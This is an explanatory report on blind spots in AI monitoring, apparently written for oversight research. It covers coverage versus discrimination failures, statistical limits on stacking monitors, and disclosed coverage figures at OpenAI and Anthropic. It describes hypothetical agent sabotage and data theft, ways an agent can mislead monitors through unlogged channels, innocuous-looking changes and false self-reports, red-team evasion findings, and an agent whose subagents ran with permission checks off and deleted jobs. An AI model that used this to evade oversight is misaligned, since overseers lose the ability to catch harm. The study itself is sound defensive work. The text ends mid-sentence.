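# Coverage and discrimination blind spots in AI monitoring

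## Two ways a monitor can miss misbehaviour

AI monitoring means checking what an AI system does, either as it works or afterwards, for signs of harmful or unauthorised behaviour. Much of it concerns agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and operating other software. The companies that build these models increasingly use agents for internal work, including safety research and training new models. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes the usual arrangement. A separate AI model reads transcripts of the agents' actions and flags whatever looks suspicious, and human reviewers then examine the flags and decide how to respond. This monitoring is "offline" because it happens after the agent has acted.

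A monitor can miss misbehaviour because it receives no record of the behaviour, or because the record it receives looks harmless. People easily confuse these failures because neither triggers an alert.

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to repair its refund system. The agent works on two machines. Software on the main machine, which holds the shop's code, sends every command and edit to a monitor. The other machine is a test server whose logs stay on its own disk. While testing the repair there, the agent copies a file of customers' card details to an outside address. No monitor flags this because none receives anything from the test server. The agent then finishes the repair on the main machine, changing four hundred lines of code. In one of them, it alters a condition so that any refund with an empty currency field skips the approval step. The monitor reads every changed line, including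 that one, and passes the change.

### From behaviour to response

Information about an agent travels a path before anyone can act on it:

behaviour → channel → record → monitor → verdict → response

A system's behaviour is whatever it does or computes. A *channel* is a route by which information about the system reaches monitors. Tool-call logs, which list the commands and programs an agent has run, are one channel, and network records are another. So is the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before or between its answers and actions. Researchers can also read a model's *activations*, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input.

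The *record* is what a channel delivers about a given piece of an AI system's behaviour. A *monitor* is anything that reads a record and returns a verdict on it. It can be a language model instructed to look for sabotage, a classifier, a fixed rule ("flag any command that deletes a database"), a person, or a *probe*, which is a small classifier that reads activations. The response is what somebody does after the verdict, such as opening the transcript, blocking the action or shutting the agent down.

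In the shop, the theft of the card file leaves this path at the first step because no channel carried it. This is a *coverage blind spot*, meaning behaviour that leaves nothing in any record the monitor reads. The test server's disk does hold a log, which an investigator could read next week, but the theft is still in a blind spot because the monitor doesn't read that log.

The altered refund condition did reach the record, and the monitor read it but did not flag it. This is a *discrimination blind spot*, meaning behaviour that is in the record but that the monitor does not tell apart from benign behaviour.

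Oversight can also fail after a monitor flags misbehaviour. If nobody opens the flagged transcript, the response has failed, but this is neither kind of blind spot because the monitor caught the misbehaviour. A reviewer who opens the transcript and wrongly clears it is acting as a second monitor, and the miss is a failure of discrimination.

The usual figures for a monitor are its *detection rate*, the share of harmful cases it flags, and its *false-alarm rate*, the share of benign cases it flags. According to GovAI, OpenAI and Anthropic estimate how well their monitors work using synthetic attacks, which are transcripts the companies construct to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might do. The experimenters give every transcript to the monitor, so the tests don't measure coverage. A monitor that flags 95% of synthetic attacks but receives only half of the agents' traffic will catch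 about 48% of real attacks if they are spread evenly across the traffic, and fewer if they are concentrated in the half it doesn't receive. This is presumably why GovAI wants companies to report separately the fraction of model outputs they monitor.

A coverage figure can mislead too. *The Two Boundaries* (2026), a paper sceptical of monitoring as a form of control, argues that covering 99% of the routes by which a system can affect the world is inadequate, because agents perform hundreds or thousands of actions per task. If each action had an independent 1% chance of going unrecorded, a task of a hundred actions would have a 63% chance of containing at least one unrecorded action. These chances are probably not independent, though, because gaps tend to occur on particular routes, as with the shop's test server, so most tasks are fully recorded and a few have many unrecorded actions. *Embedded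 Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) mentions such a gap at Anthropic, where internal monitoring missed every call made by subagents (helper agents that another agent starts).

### Could an ideal reader have caught it?

We can usually tell which kind of miss occurred by asking whether an ideal reader, given the same record and unlimited time, could have caught the misbehaviour. This reader knows everything about programming and about how honest and dishonest agents behave, and never gets tired, but has no information beyond the record.

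The question does not arise for the card file, because there is no record to give a monitor. Fixing this means either connecting the test server's logs to one or barring the agent from the server. Both options have drawbacks. On logging, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) point out in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that logs of every model call, reasoning step and tool use soon become impractical to store and process, and that the data often sits with several firms that do not share it.

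A good programmer with a free afternoon would look at the refund condition and wonder why an empty currency field should waive approval. The record of this change differs from the records of honest changes, but the monitor missed the difference. This is a *recoverable miss*, which means that a better monitor or an additional one could catch it. The monitor could be improved with a stronger model, clearer instructions or more computation per transcript. There are ways to limit the extra computation. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one set of real-time classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier analysis only on the small share that the light check flags.

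Suppose the agent leaves the approval step alone and instead adds a line that sends a copy of every refund receipt to a new web address owned by a thief. The comment on the line is "finance archive". Honest changes at this shop add archive addresses just as often and in the same words, and the code doesn't show who owns an address. Even the ideal reader can't flag the theft without also flagging every honest line like it. This is an *unrecoverable miss*. Harmful and benign behaviour produce the same records equally often, so no monitor on that channel can tell the harmful cases apart except by luck.

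More logging would not help either, because the log of code changes is already complete. The shop needs a different kind of evidence, which is easy to get in this case. A list of the addresses the company owns would immediately show whether a new address is one of them. Where no such evidence exists, the remaining option is to take the decision away from the agent, for example by requiring a manager to approve any new address.

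So "no record", "yes" and "no" each need a different fix, and a fix for one mostly doesn't help with the others. Using a stronger model to read the main machine's log won't show what happened on the test server, and adding the test server's log won't help the monitor catch the refund condition, which was already in its input.

The answer to this question is a matter of degree. "Equally often" describes a whole class of behaviour, not a single transcript, and the records of harmful and honest changes can differ without clearly revealing which are harmful. Suppose a certain odd-looking line appears in two of every hundred harmful changes and one of every hundred honest ones. An ideal reader can use that line, but it is weak evidence, and acting on it means false alarms. Where honest changes vastly outnumber harmful ones, nearly every flag will fall on an honest programmer or agent, so even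 when the answer is "yes", reviewers will spend time checking honest work.

### A second radiologist or a different scan

Breast cancer screening programmes have used both kinds of repair for decades and have measured them. When a radiologist finds no cancer on a mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) and the woman turns out to have it, a hospital can ask for a second opinion on the same image or take another kind of image.

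Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screening mammograms in the south of the Netherlands. Two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing the other's view, and the programme called a woman back if either found something suspicious. The first reader found 616 cancers. The second found 82 more, which raised the yield from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1000 screens. Those 82 were recoverable misses, since the second reader found them in the same images the first had passed. The second reader also called back 530 women who did not have cancer, which raised false alarms from 23.4 to 28.7 per 1000 screens.

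Even so, another 162 cancers were found before the women's next screening. Some had probably grown since the last one, and a third reader might have spotted some others, but the rest may have left nothing on the image that any reader could use. Dense breast tissue makes this last case more likely because it lowers the sensitivity of mammography.

The DENSE trial, also Dutch, invited women aged 50 to 75 with extremely dense breasts and a normal mammogram to have an MRI scan, which builds an image with magnetic fields. *The paradox of MRI for breast cancer screening* reports that the first round of scans found 16.5 additional cancers per 1000 examinations. Between screenings, 2.5 cancers per 1000 surfaced among the women invited, compared with 5.0 among those not invited. Double reading is standard in the Dutch programme, so two radiologists had presumably passed most of these mammograms already.

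The difference between 16.5 and the second reader's 0.8 does not show that a new scan is twenty times better than a new reader, because the DENSE women all had the breast type in which mammography does worst, while Coolen and colleagues studied everyone who came for screening. The DENSE trial also does not show that every cancer the MRI found was invisible on the mammogram. *Randomized trial of surveillance with abbreviated MRI in women*, which studied women with a history of breast cancer, offers a little direct evidence on that point. MRI found only five cancers in the breast, and radiologists could not find any of them on the mammograms even when they went back to look.

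*Comparison of supplemental breast cancer imaging techniques* (Gilbert, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports interim results from a British trial that, unlike the earlier Dutch one, compared several techniques. The women in it had dense breasts and a normal mammogram. A shortened MRI scan found 17.4 cancers per 1000 examinations, an X-ray taken after an injection of contrast dye found 19.2, and automated ultrasound found 4.2. All three are new channels in the sense used here, but they were far from equally useful. A new channel is only as useful as the difference it shows between sick and healthy tissue, and that difference may be small.

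In *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*, reviewers went back to the earlier mammograms of women with a known cancer and sorted the cases into three groups. Some cancers had been obvious at the time and deserved a recall, some had left no finding at all, and some showed minor signs that did not necessarily warrant a recall. This last group falls between a failure of discrimination and a failure of coverage. The reviewers knew there was a cancer and where it was, which makes suspicious signs much easier to spot. Anyone who reviews an AI incident will have the same bias. A fair test would mix harmful records with benign ones and not tell the reviewers which were which.

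### The names, and the claim

"Coverage blind spot" and "discrimination blind spot" are descriptions, not settled terminology. Charnock and colleagues come closest to this distinction, with separate headings for monitor coverage, monitor accuracy, and escalation and review. However, their coverage heading includes triage rules that send risky activity to a weak monitor, and by the definitions above, a weak monitor that reads the activity and passes it has a discrimination blind spot. Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, list the measures that Google DeepMind uses: coverage, recall (the fraction of misaligned behaviours caught) and time-to-response. *The Two Boundaries* groups actions that no monitor observes with actions that only look benign individually. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, uses "discrimination" for any distinction an observer can draw,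 so a missing log would also count as a failure of discrimination.

*Stacking* means adding monitors and combining their verdicts, whether they read the same channel or different ones. The Dutch rule of recalling a woman when either radiologist objects is a simple stack on one channel. A stack gains less when its monitors have *correlated errors*, meaning they are wrong on the same cases more often than they would be if their errors were independent. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful changes would together miss 1% if their errors were independent. If both are copies of one model with slightly different instructions, they could together miss close to 10%.

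A hypothesis worth testing is that adding monitors to the same channel does nothing for coverage blind spots, and helps with discrimination blind spots only where the record differs between harmful and benign behaviour. The condition is needed because of cases like the thief's archive address, where the record is the same for both.

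## Why more monitors cannot recover what a record leaves out

A monitor's only information about an agent's behaviour is the record it reads. If two situations leave the same record, a monitor has no basis for treating them differently, and neither does any group of monitors that read that record.

Suppose that on Monday the online shop's agent runs some tests on the test server, whose logs no monitor receives. On Tuesday it runs the same tests and also copies the card file to an outside address. The main machine's log, r, is identical on both days. A monitor's verdict is a function m(r) of that log, so it is also the same on both days.

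Now the shop installs ten monitors. They return verdicts m₁(r), m₂(r) and so on, and a rule combines them into one decision. The rule might raise an alarm if any monitor flags r, take a majority vote, or pass all ten verdicts and their explanations to an eleventh model. In each case the rule uses only what the monitors computed from r, so its decision depends on r alone. The shop therefore can't get an alarm about the theft without also getting one about the honest tests.

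Language models choose their words partly at random, so a monitor may flag a log on one run and pass it on the next. This variation can't recover what the log leaves out, because it doesn't depend on what happened on the test server. If two days leave identical logs, the chance of an alarm is the same for both.

Information theorists call this argument the data-processing inequality. Processing a signal, whether the processing is deterministic or random, cannot increase the information the signal carries about its source. Here the source is the agent's behaviour, the signal is the record, and the processing is whatever the monitors do with it.

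Whether another monitor can recover missing information depends on what counts as the record. A reviewer who phones the finance department to ask about a new web address is using information outside the log. So is a monitor that can open the test server's disk, or one that comes with a list of the addresses the company owns. Adding such a monitor also adds a source of information, which may be the reason it catches more. So if a second monitor catches something the first one missed, it is worth checking whether it read anything the first one didn't.

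*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) introduces pairs of agent tasks that can test this. The two tasks in each pair share the same tools and instructions but differ in one fact, such as a line of company policy or the status of a ticket, that decides whether the agent may take a critical action such as exporting data. Until that fact appears, the two versions are statistically identical. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, monitors forecasting a violation scored between 0.48 and 0.51 before the fact appeared. Once the agent had read the fact and was about to act, a classifier reading the agent's activations scored 0.94, and monitors reading the text did about as well.

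The design guarantees scores near 0.5, so these scores confirm only that nothing leaked between the two versions. The more useful result is the jump afterwards, which came from a fact entering the record and from the agent's plans that followed, not from adding monitors. A monitor with its own access to the ticket system could presumably have found the fact before the agent did.

### When another monitor helps

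Mahran gives a general version of the argument in a preprint, a paper released before peer review. He describes an observer by grouping the situations it cannot tell apart into what he calls cells. His Lemma 4, "judgement is bounded by perception", states that anything an observer computes from what it perceives is the same for every situation in a cell. The proof takes one line, so the paper's preprint status matters less here than the lemma's assumptions. An observer's output must depend only on what it currently perceives, with no memory of earlier cases, and any random choice counts as part of the input.

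Mahran illustrates this with a judge who marks worked solutions to a problem. The reasoning in each solution is either valid or flawed, and the final answer is a digit from 0 to 9, which makes twenty kinds of solution. If the judge's instructions cover only the final answer, the judge sorts the solutions into ten cells, each holding a valid and a flawed solution with the same answer. Longer instructions about the final answer cannot split these cells. A second judge who reads only the reasoning has just two cells, valid and flawed, but together the two judges can tell all twenty kinds apart.

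By Proposition 21, a new monitor lets a group distinguish more situations exactly when it can distinguish a pair that no existing member can. In this example, a hundred more judges that read only final answers would therefore add nothing.

Taken literally, though, the proposition seems to rule out a benefit that a second reader can provide. In the Dutch screening programme, the second radiologist found 82 cancers in images that the first had passed. Yet in Mahran's model, an observer that can repeat its input word for word can tell that input apart from every other. A language model that can quote any line of a log therefore already distinguishes any two different logs, so a second model reading the same log would add nothing.

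These are compatible because, as Mahran stresses, a monitor must be able to tell two inputs apart to judge them correctly, but it can still misjudge them. A second monitor might work out why the altered refund condition mattered, even though the first had read the same line and passed it. So Proposition 21 limits what a group of monitors could possibly distinguish, but we can't use it to work out how many recoverable misses another monitor would catch.

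An older result about juries shows the limit of adding more readers. Under the classical jury theorem, a large enough jury is almost certain to reach the right verdict if each juror is more likely right than wrong and jurors err independently. Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, point out that real jurors all hear the same evidence, which may be misleading, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair onto a crime scene. In their model, each juror tries to reach the verdict that an ideal observer would reach from the evidence. As the jury grows, its majority almost always matches that ideal verdict, so its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

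Suppose the evidence points the right way in 90% of cases, and each juror has a 60% chance of reading it as the ideal observer would. One juror is then right 58% of the time, and a majority of 101 jurors is right about 88% of the time. Adding jurors helps a lot, but the evidence limits a jury of any size to 90%.

Condorcet's jury theorem needs each juror to judge the evidence correctly more than half the time, and monitors looking for subtle sabotage may not be that accurate. If three independent monitors each flag 30% of harmful changes, a majority vote catches only 22% of them, fewer than one monitor catches alone. Raising an alarm whenever any one of them flags a change catches 66%, but it also produces more false alarms.

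### When the agent writes part of the record

So far we have assumed that the agent cannot alter the record. But an agent writes its own reasoning and reports, and it can write them to mislead. According to Mahran's Proposition 23, an agent that controls one channel can pass off one situation as another only if the two situations look the same on every other channel.

Each added monitoring channel rules out only the lies that conflict with what it records. Suppose the shop's agent writes a report at the end of each day, and the only other evidence is the main machine's log. After stealing the card file, the agent can report that it "ran the tests on the test server", because the log looks the same either way. Then the shop starts recording how much data leaves the test server. Tests send out almost nothing and the card file is large, so that report would conflict with the new record. But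 if the record shows the amount of data and not where it went, the agent could still report that it uploaded a large backup to the company's own storage. Recording the destination too would rule out that lie.

The proposition depends on two conditions. First, somebody has to check the channels against each other. If the network team has the traffic figures and nobody compares them with the agent's report, the first lie works as well as it did before. Second, the agent's lying must not alter the remaining channels. If the agent can also edit the traffic figures, adding them gains little.

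Written reasoning has trouble meeting this second condition because the same computation produces a model's reasoning and its answer. Mahran notes that a model altering its reasoning to conceal something may also change its answer. That can help the overseer, since the two may then not match. For the same reason, asking a model to explain itself in text it already controls does not add an independent channel. A log the model cannot write to does add one, as does a probe on its activations, to the extent that the model cannot shape them.

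### Records that partly overlap

In Mahran's cells, two situations either look the same to an observer or they don't. He leaves open how far his results extend to observers that can only partly tell situations apart. Most monitoring is partial in this way. For example, harmful changes to the shop's code look odd somewhat more often than honest ones do.

Imagine a list of every possible record, showing how often harmful behaviour produces it and how often benign behaviour does. A monitor flags some of the records on this list. The gap between its detection rate and its false-alarm rate is widest if it flags exactly the records which harmful behaviour produces more often. Statisticians call this widest gap the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, so for any monitor:

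detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ total variation distance

The distance is 0 when harmful and benign behaviour produce each record equally often, and 1 when they never produce the same record. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) connects this distance to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests, which implies that every test sometimes errs unless the two distributions of records essentially do not overlap.

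If the distance is 0.3 and the company tolerates 1% false alarms, no monitor can detect more than 31% of harmful behaviour. The same limit applies to any number of monitors with a combined false-alarm rate of 1%, because together they form a single rule for flagging records.

Real performance can be far below this ceiling. Suppose 30% of harmful changes contain a certain line and honest changes never do. The distance is 0.3, and a monitor that flags the line catches 30% of harmful changes with no false alarms. Suppose instead that the line appears in 60% of harmful changes and 30% of honest ones. The distance is still 0.3, but a monitor that flagged every such line would raise false alarms on 30% of honest changes. To keep false alarms to 1%, it could flag only one in thirty of these lines, and it would then catch 2% of harmful changes.

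If a monitor detects 60% of harmful cases with 1% false alarms, the distance is at least 0.59 for the cases in the test. But poor performance doesn't show that the distance is small, because a better monitor might do well on the same records. Repeated failure is therefore only weak evidence that a miss is unrecoverable. A stronger argument would show that the fact which made the behaviour harmful never entered the record, as with the ownership of the thief's archive address.

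*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) derives a related limit for monitors that read a model's reasoning. It compares the best possible monitor that reads both the prompt and the reasoning with the best possible one that reads only the prompt. Reading the reasoning improves accuracy by at most √(2I), where I is the information that the reasoning adds about the property of interest, such as whether the model's code cheats on its tests. If the reasoning adds no information, the gain is zero. If I is 0.02, in units based on natural logarithms, the gain is at most 20 percentage points. Once I reaches 0.5, the formula permits a gain of 100 points, so the limit is useful only when the reasoning adds little information.

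A model's reasoning can reveal a lot about what the model will do and still not help a monitor. For example, it might describe in detail which sorting method the model will use without indicating whether the model will tamper with the tests. Anwar and colleagues therefore call information about the output necessary but not sufficient for monitoring.

Anwar and colleagues also ask why practical monitors fall short of the best possible one, and find two kinds of error. An "information gap" arises when the monitor reads the reasoning and wrongly predicts what the model will do next. Despite the name, nothing is missing from the record. "Elicitation error" arises when the monitor misjudges whether an output has the property it is meant to detect. Both produce what this report calls recoverable misses. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate with current models, which are not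 yet good at hiding meaning in their reasoning. If they are right, there is still a good deal to gain from better monitors of the reasoning.

### A thousand harmful acts

Suppose an agent commits 1,000 harmful acts. Of these, 100 leave nothing in any record that a monitor reads, 200 leave records identical to those of benign acts, and 700 leave distinguishable records. Each monitor catches 60% of these 700 acts and also flags 1% of benign acts. The company investigates whenever any monitor raises an alarm.

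| Monitors | Caught, independent errors | Caught, fully correlated errors | False-alarm rate, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 420 | 420 | 1% |
| 2 | 588 | 420 | 1.99% |
| 3 | 655 | 420 | 2.97% |
| 10 | just under 700 | 420 | 9.56% |

If the monitors' errors are independent, the second monitor catches 60% of the 280 acts the first missed, and the third catches 60% of the remaining 112. Adding more monitors brings the total closer to 700 but never above it. If their errors are fully correlated, they all catch the same 420 acts, and the extra monitors add neither detections nor false alarms.

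The table leaves out harmful acts flagged by chance. A monitor that flags 1% of benign records will also flag about 1% of the 200 harmful records that look just like benign ones, so three independent monitors would together catch about six more acts. Flagging benign-looking records at random at the same rate would catch the same share, so these flags are not useful detections.

Even a small false alarm percentage can produce many false alarms when harmful acts are rare. Suppose the 1,000 harmful acts are scattered among a million acts in total. One monitor then produces about 10,000 false alarms, or about 24 for each harmful act it catches. Three monitors produce about 29,700. The second and third monitors together catch 235 more harmful acts, with about 84 more false alarms for each.

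Independent errors are also harder to get than they sound. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the 400 easy acts and 20% of the 300 hard ones. One monitor still catches 420 of the 700. Suppose also that the monitors have nothing in common, so their errors on any particular act are independent. Three of them catch 546 acts, instead of the 655 they would catch if every act were equally hard to detect, because they all tend to miss the hard ones. So errors can be correlated even when the monitors come from different companies and run on different models, and experimenters have to measure how strongly.

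A fourth independent monitor in the original example would catch 27 more acts. Connecting the unmonitored route to the existing three could catch up to 94 of the 100 unrecorded acts, if the new records were as readable as the 700. A check that looked up the fact missing from the other 200, such as who owns an address, could catch up to 200. These last two figures are best cases, because a newly connected log may be hard to interpret and the missing fact may not be written down anywhere. But even a perfect fourth monitor would catch only 45 more acts, because the existing three miss only 45 of the 700.

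### More readers and more episodes

Ten monitors reading the same transcript still have only one record between them. When one monitor reads ten transcripts, small differences between harmful and benign behaviour can add up across them.

The last section mentioned an odd-looking line that appears in 2% of harmful changes and 1% of honest ones. If this is the only difference, the total variation distance for a single change is 0.01, so no monitor's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than one percentage point. Over thousands of changes by the same agent, though, a monitor could count how many contain the line and check whether the rate is closer to 1% or 2%.

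By Stein's lemma, if the false-alarm rate is fixed and the monitor sees n independent episodes, the chance that it misses a harmful agent shrinks roughly as e^(−nD), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between benign and harmful records. This measure of difference is zero only when the two distributions are the same. For the odd line, D is about 0.0031, so the formula gives about 1,500 changes to bring the chance of a miss down to 1%. But the formula is an approximation for large n and omits terms that matter when n is smaller. A direct calculation with false alarms and misses both at 1% gives about 3,100 changes, which a busy coding agent could produce fairly quickly.

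A monitor has to keep a tally across transcripts to use this evidence. If it judges each transcript separately and keeps no record of the results, the three-thousandth transcript is as hard to judge as the first.

The calculation also assumes that a harmful agent does harm in every change it makes. An agent that did so in only 1% of its changes would produce the odd line at a rate of 1.01% instead of 1%, and the monitor would need more than 20 million changes to detect the difference. By then the damage may already be done, since a single theft of the card file is enough. Counting across episodes is therefore a reasonable way to find out whether a model sabotages its work persistently, but it is poorly suited to catching one rare act.

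When harmful and benign records have the same distribution, D is zero and no evidence accumulates. If an agent adds thieves' archive addresses at the same rate that honest agents add real ones, a monitor can't distinguish it from an honest agent even after a million changes. If the agent added the thieves' addresses on top of the usual honest ones, a tally would show the total rising, even though no single change looked wrong. To stay hidden in the long run, it would have to add the thieves' addresses instead of the honest ones, and the finance department might then notice that its archive had stopped filling up.

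### Is a missing record only an extreme case?

A sceptic could object that the two kinds of blind spot are the same, because we can always treat "no entry" as a possible record. The theft on the test server and an honest test run then both produce "no entry" on the main machine, so the distance between their records is zero. By this reasoning, a coverage blind spot is the most extreme unrecoverable miss.

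This is formally correct. The data-processing argument and Mahran's model both apply equally to two identical logs and two empty ones. In either case, adding monitors to the channel achieves nothing.

Coverage and discrimination blind spots are worth distinguishing because they need different repairs, as the shop's cases showed. The shop's existing monitor would probably flag the theft of the card file if it received the test server's log. Finding the fact that would expose an innocent-looking record can be much harder, and there may be no register of an agent's intentions to consult.

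Companies can also measure coverage and detection separately, and only detection requires examples of harmful behaviour. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) uses the monitor's detection rate as its main measure and leaves aside whether the monitor sees all the relevant traffic, though it notes that red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to defeat a system's safeguards, have found weaknesses in coverage.

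### Do gaps leave traces?

Another objection is that almost everything that happens on a computer leaves a trace somewhere. Data that leaves a server uses bandwidth, and every call to a language model appears on a bill. Perhaps a good enough monitor could use these traces to work out what is missing from the log.

A monitor could use the provider's bill and the bandwidth figures if it received them, but they are separate from the main machine's log, and a monitor that reads only that log cannot use them. *The Two Boundaries* states that "the monitor does not know what it does not see." Where the company does collect such figures, comparing them with the log can reveal gaps with little effort. If the provider's bill lists 1,000 model calls and the log contains 900, 100 calls went unrecorded. Proposition 23 requires this kind of cross-checking.

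The comparison shows that a gap exists but not what happened in it. A hundred unlogged calls might all be harmless retries. In the shop, the main machine's log probably contains the command the agent used to connect to the test server on both Monday and Tuesday. A careful monitor could flag the hour each day when the agent was out of sight, and somebody could go and read the test server's disk. If the monitor treated every such hour as a theft, it would report a theft on Monday too.

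If every agent had to write an entry each minute and honest agents always did, a missing entry would distinguish harmful records from benign ones, and a monitor could flag it. In practice, logging software crashes and networks drop messages, so honest agents miss entries too, and the more often they do, the less useful a gap is as a signal. *The Two Boundaries* favours a stricter arrangement in which recording an action is part of carrying it out, so that neither can happen without the other. That would have helped with the card file only if the test server had been part of the arrangement.

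## Agent activity that no monitor read: the coverage figures at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed how much of their own agents' activity a monitor reads. The figures range from 0.02% to 99.9%, mostly because they cover different kinds of activity.

### The 99.9% claim

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what a model's makers intend. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful models at the time. It read everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and chain of thought. OpenAI sent the more severe cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. The unmonitored traffic, under 0.1%, came mainly from custom or local setups, which presumably did not send their logs to the usual place.

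By then the system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of transcripts. IT Brief UK reported that about 1,000 conversations had triggered moderate alerts, many of them during deliberate internal tests, and that no real conversation had reached the highest alert level. The monitor had also flagged every case that employees reported separately.

That last result is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet measure misses on real traffic, and employee reports can't be used to count them, because a case that both the staff and the monitor missed appears on neither list. If employees had reported 30 cases and the monitor had flagged all of them, that would be good evidence that it misses fewer than about 10% of the cases employees notice, but employees are unlikely to notice a subtle act of sabotage.

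### What METR estimated

OpenAI let two outside researchers, one each from the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, examine the system from 21 July to 11 August (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). The researchers could read OpenAI's code and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, and left out changes that OpenAI was still making.

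OpenAI's internal agents sent traffic through the Responses API, the interface software uses to call OpenAI's models. By one estimate, roughly 75% to 94% of this traffic was eligible for monitoring, counting only models that matched or exceeded GPT-5.5. For internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 99.2%. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*, adds that the first estimate was substantially uncertain in both directions, so the true share may lie outside that range.

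OpenAI's March coverage figure of 99.9% was for coding traffic, and its nearest equivalent in July is the 99.2% for Codex. The lower July range, which includes 75%, describes a broader category that also covers agents staff build for themselves by calling the models directly. The July estimate also concerns newer models, so coverage did not necessarily fall from 99.9% to 75%. The two coding figures may not measure the same traffic, but if they do, the unmonitored share grew at least eightfold, from under 0.1% to 0.8%. We cannot average the two July figures because Codex can call models through the Responses API, so the categories may overlap.

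"Eligible" traffic is traffic the monitor was supposed to read. Constantin (2026), in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, reports METR's estimate that the monitor did not read about 10% of eligible Codex traffic from May to July, because of a fault that OpenAI staff had spotted before the review and fixed during it. If 99.2% of Codex traffic was eligible and the monitor read 90% of that, it read about 89% of all Codex traffic. The unread share was then about 11%, roughly thirteen times the 0.8% that was ineligible.

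According to Constantin, the monitor also did not cover reinforcement learning when the review began. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks, often with real tools, and learns from a score. However, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's earlier monitoring as especially focused on internal deployments and on reinforcement learning runs for its frontier models. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI had a separate monitor for training.

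The reviewers also found weaknesses that could have let agents avoid monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the patches. Outsiders cannot fully check the review itself. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. METR's range is still better evidence of coverage than OpenAI's own claim, because the people who produced it had access to the code and no product to defend.

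### Sampling at Anthropic

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them highly robust. Some of the evidence came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* says he was asked to imagine he was an evil Claude and find a way to launch such a deployment without getting caught. One finding was that some cloud jobs ran outside monitoring. The subagent calls that Charnock and colleagues mention were another such coverage gap.

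The scope of monitoring at that time helps explain such gaps. The section on automatic offline monitoring in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is about the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When a company defines coverage by product, an agent started another way can fall outside it without anyone deciding to exclude it.

By August Anthropic was monitoring many more kinds of traffic, though some of them very thinly. A commentary on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the rates from the company's 186-page report of that month:

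| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

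The monitor in the first row reads only the output, so its coverage is less complete than it looks. If an agent deletes a directory, the output may not show whether the user asked it to. According to the commentary, roughly half of the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from agent software reach the monitor that reads both prompt and output.

Persistent misbehaviour eventually reaches a monitor that samples calls at random, but never reaches one if the machine doesn't send its logs. If Anthropic picks calls independently at 0.2%, a single harmful call has a 1 in 500 chance of reaching the monitor. An agent that makes 100 harmful calls has an 18% chance that at least one does, and it takes about 350 for even odds. At a 25% sampling rate, ten harmful calls are enough for a 94% chance. These are only the chances that the monitor receives a harmful call, and it may not recognise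 a long attack from one call in the middle.

Anthropic's August report includes a case of that second kind. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started subagents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

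Anthropic could recover more after a different lapse because it still had transcripts. From May 2025 to April 2026, traffic from the outside contractors who give feedback on its models ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biology questions. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the logging of their flags, so nothing reached review. The lapse affected about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later ran a newer model over the transcripts it had retained. The model flagged 62 that did not come from deliberate testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. Storing transcripts allows a company to review them months later, but that is too late to prevent any harm that happens sooner.

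### Traffic share and misbehaviour share

Monitoring that covers 94% of a company's agent traffic covers 94% of the agents' misbehaviour only if misbehaviour is equally common in the covered and uncovered traffic.

Imagine a million transcripts, of which 940,000 reach a monitor. Suppose one in 10,000 of these contains something harmful, which makes 94. In the 60,000 that reach no monitor, harm is ten times as common, which makes 60. The monitor then receives 94 of the 154 harmful transcripts, or 61%. In general, if c is the share of traffic covered and misbehaviour is k times as common in the rest, then

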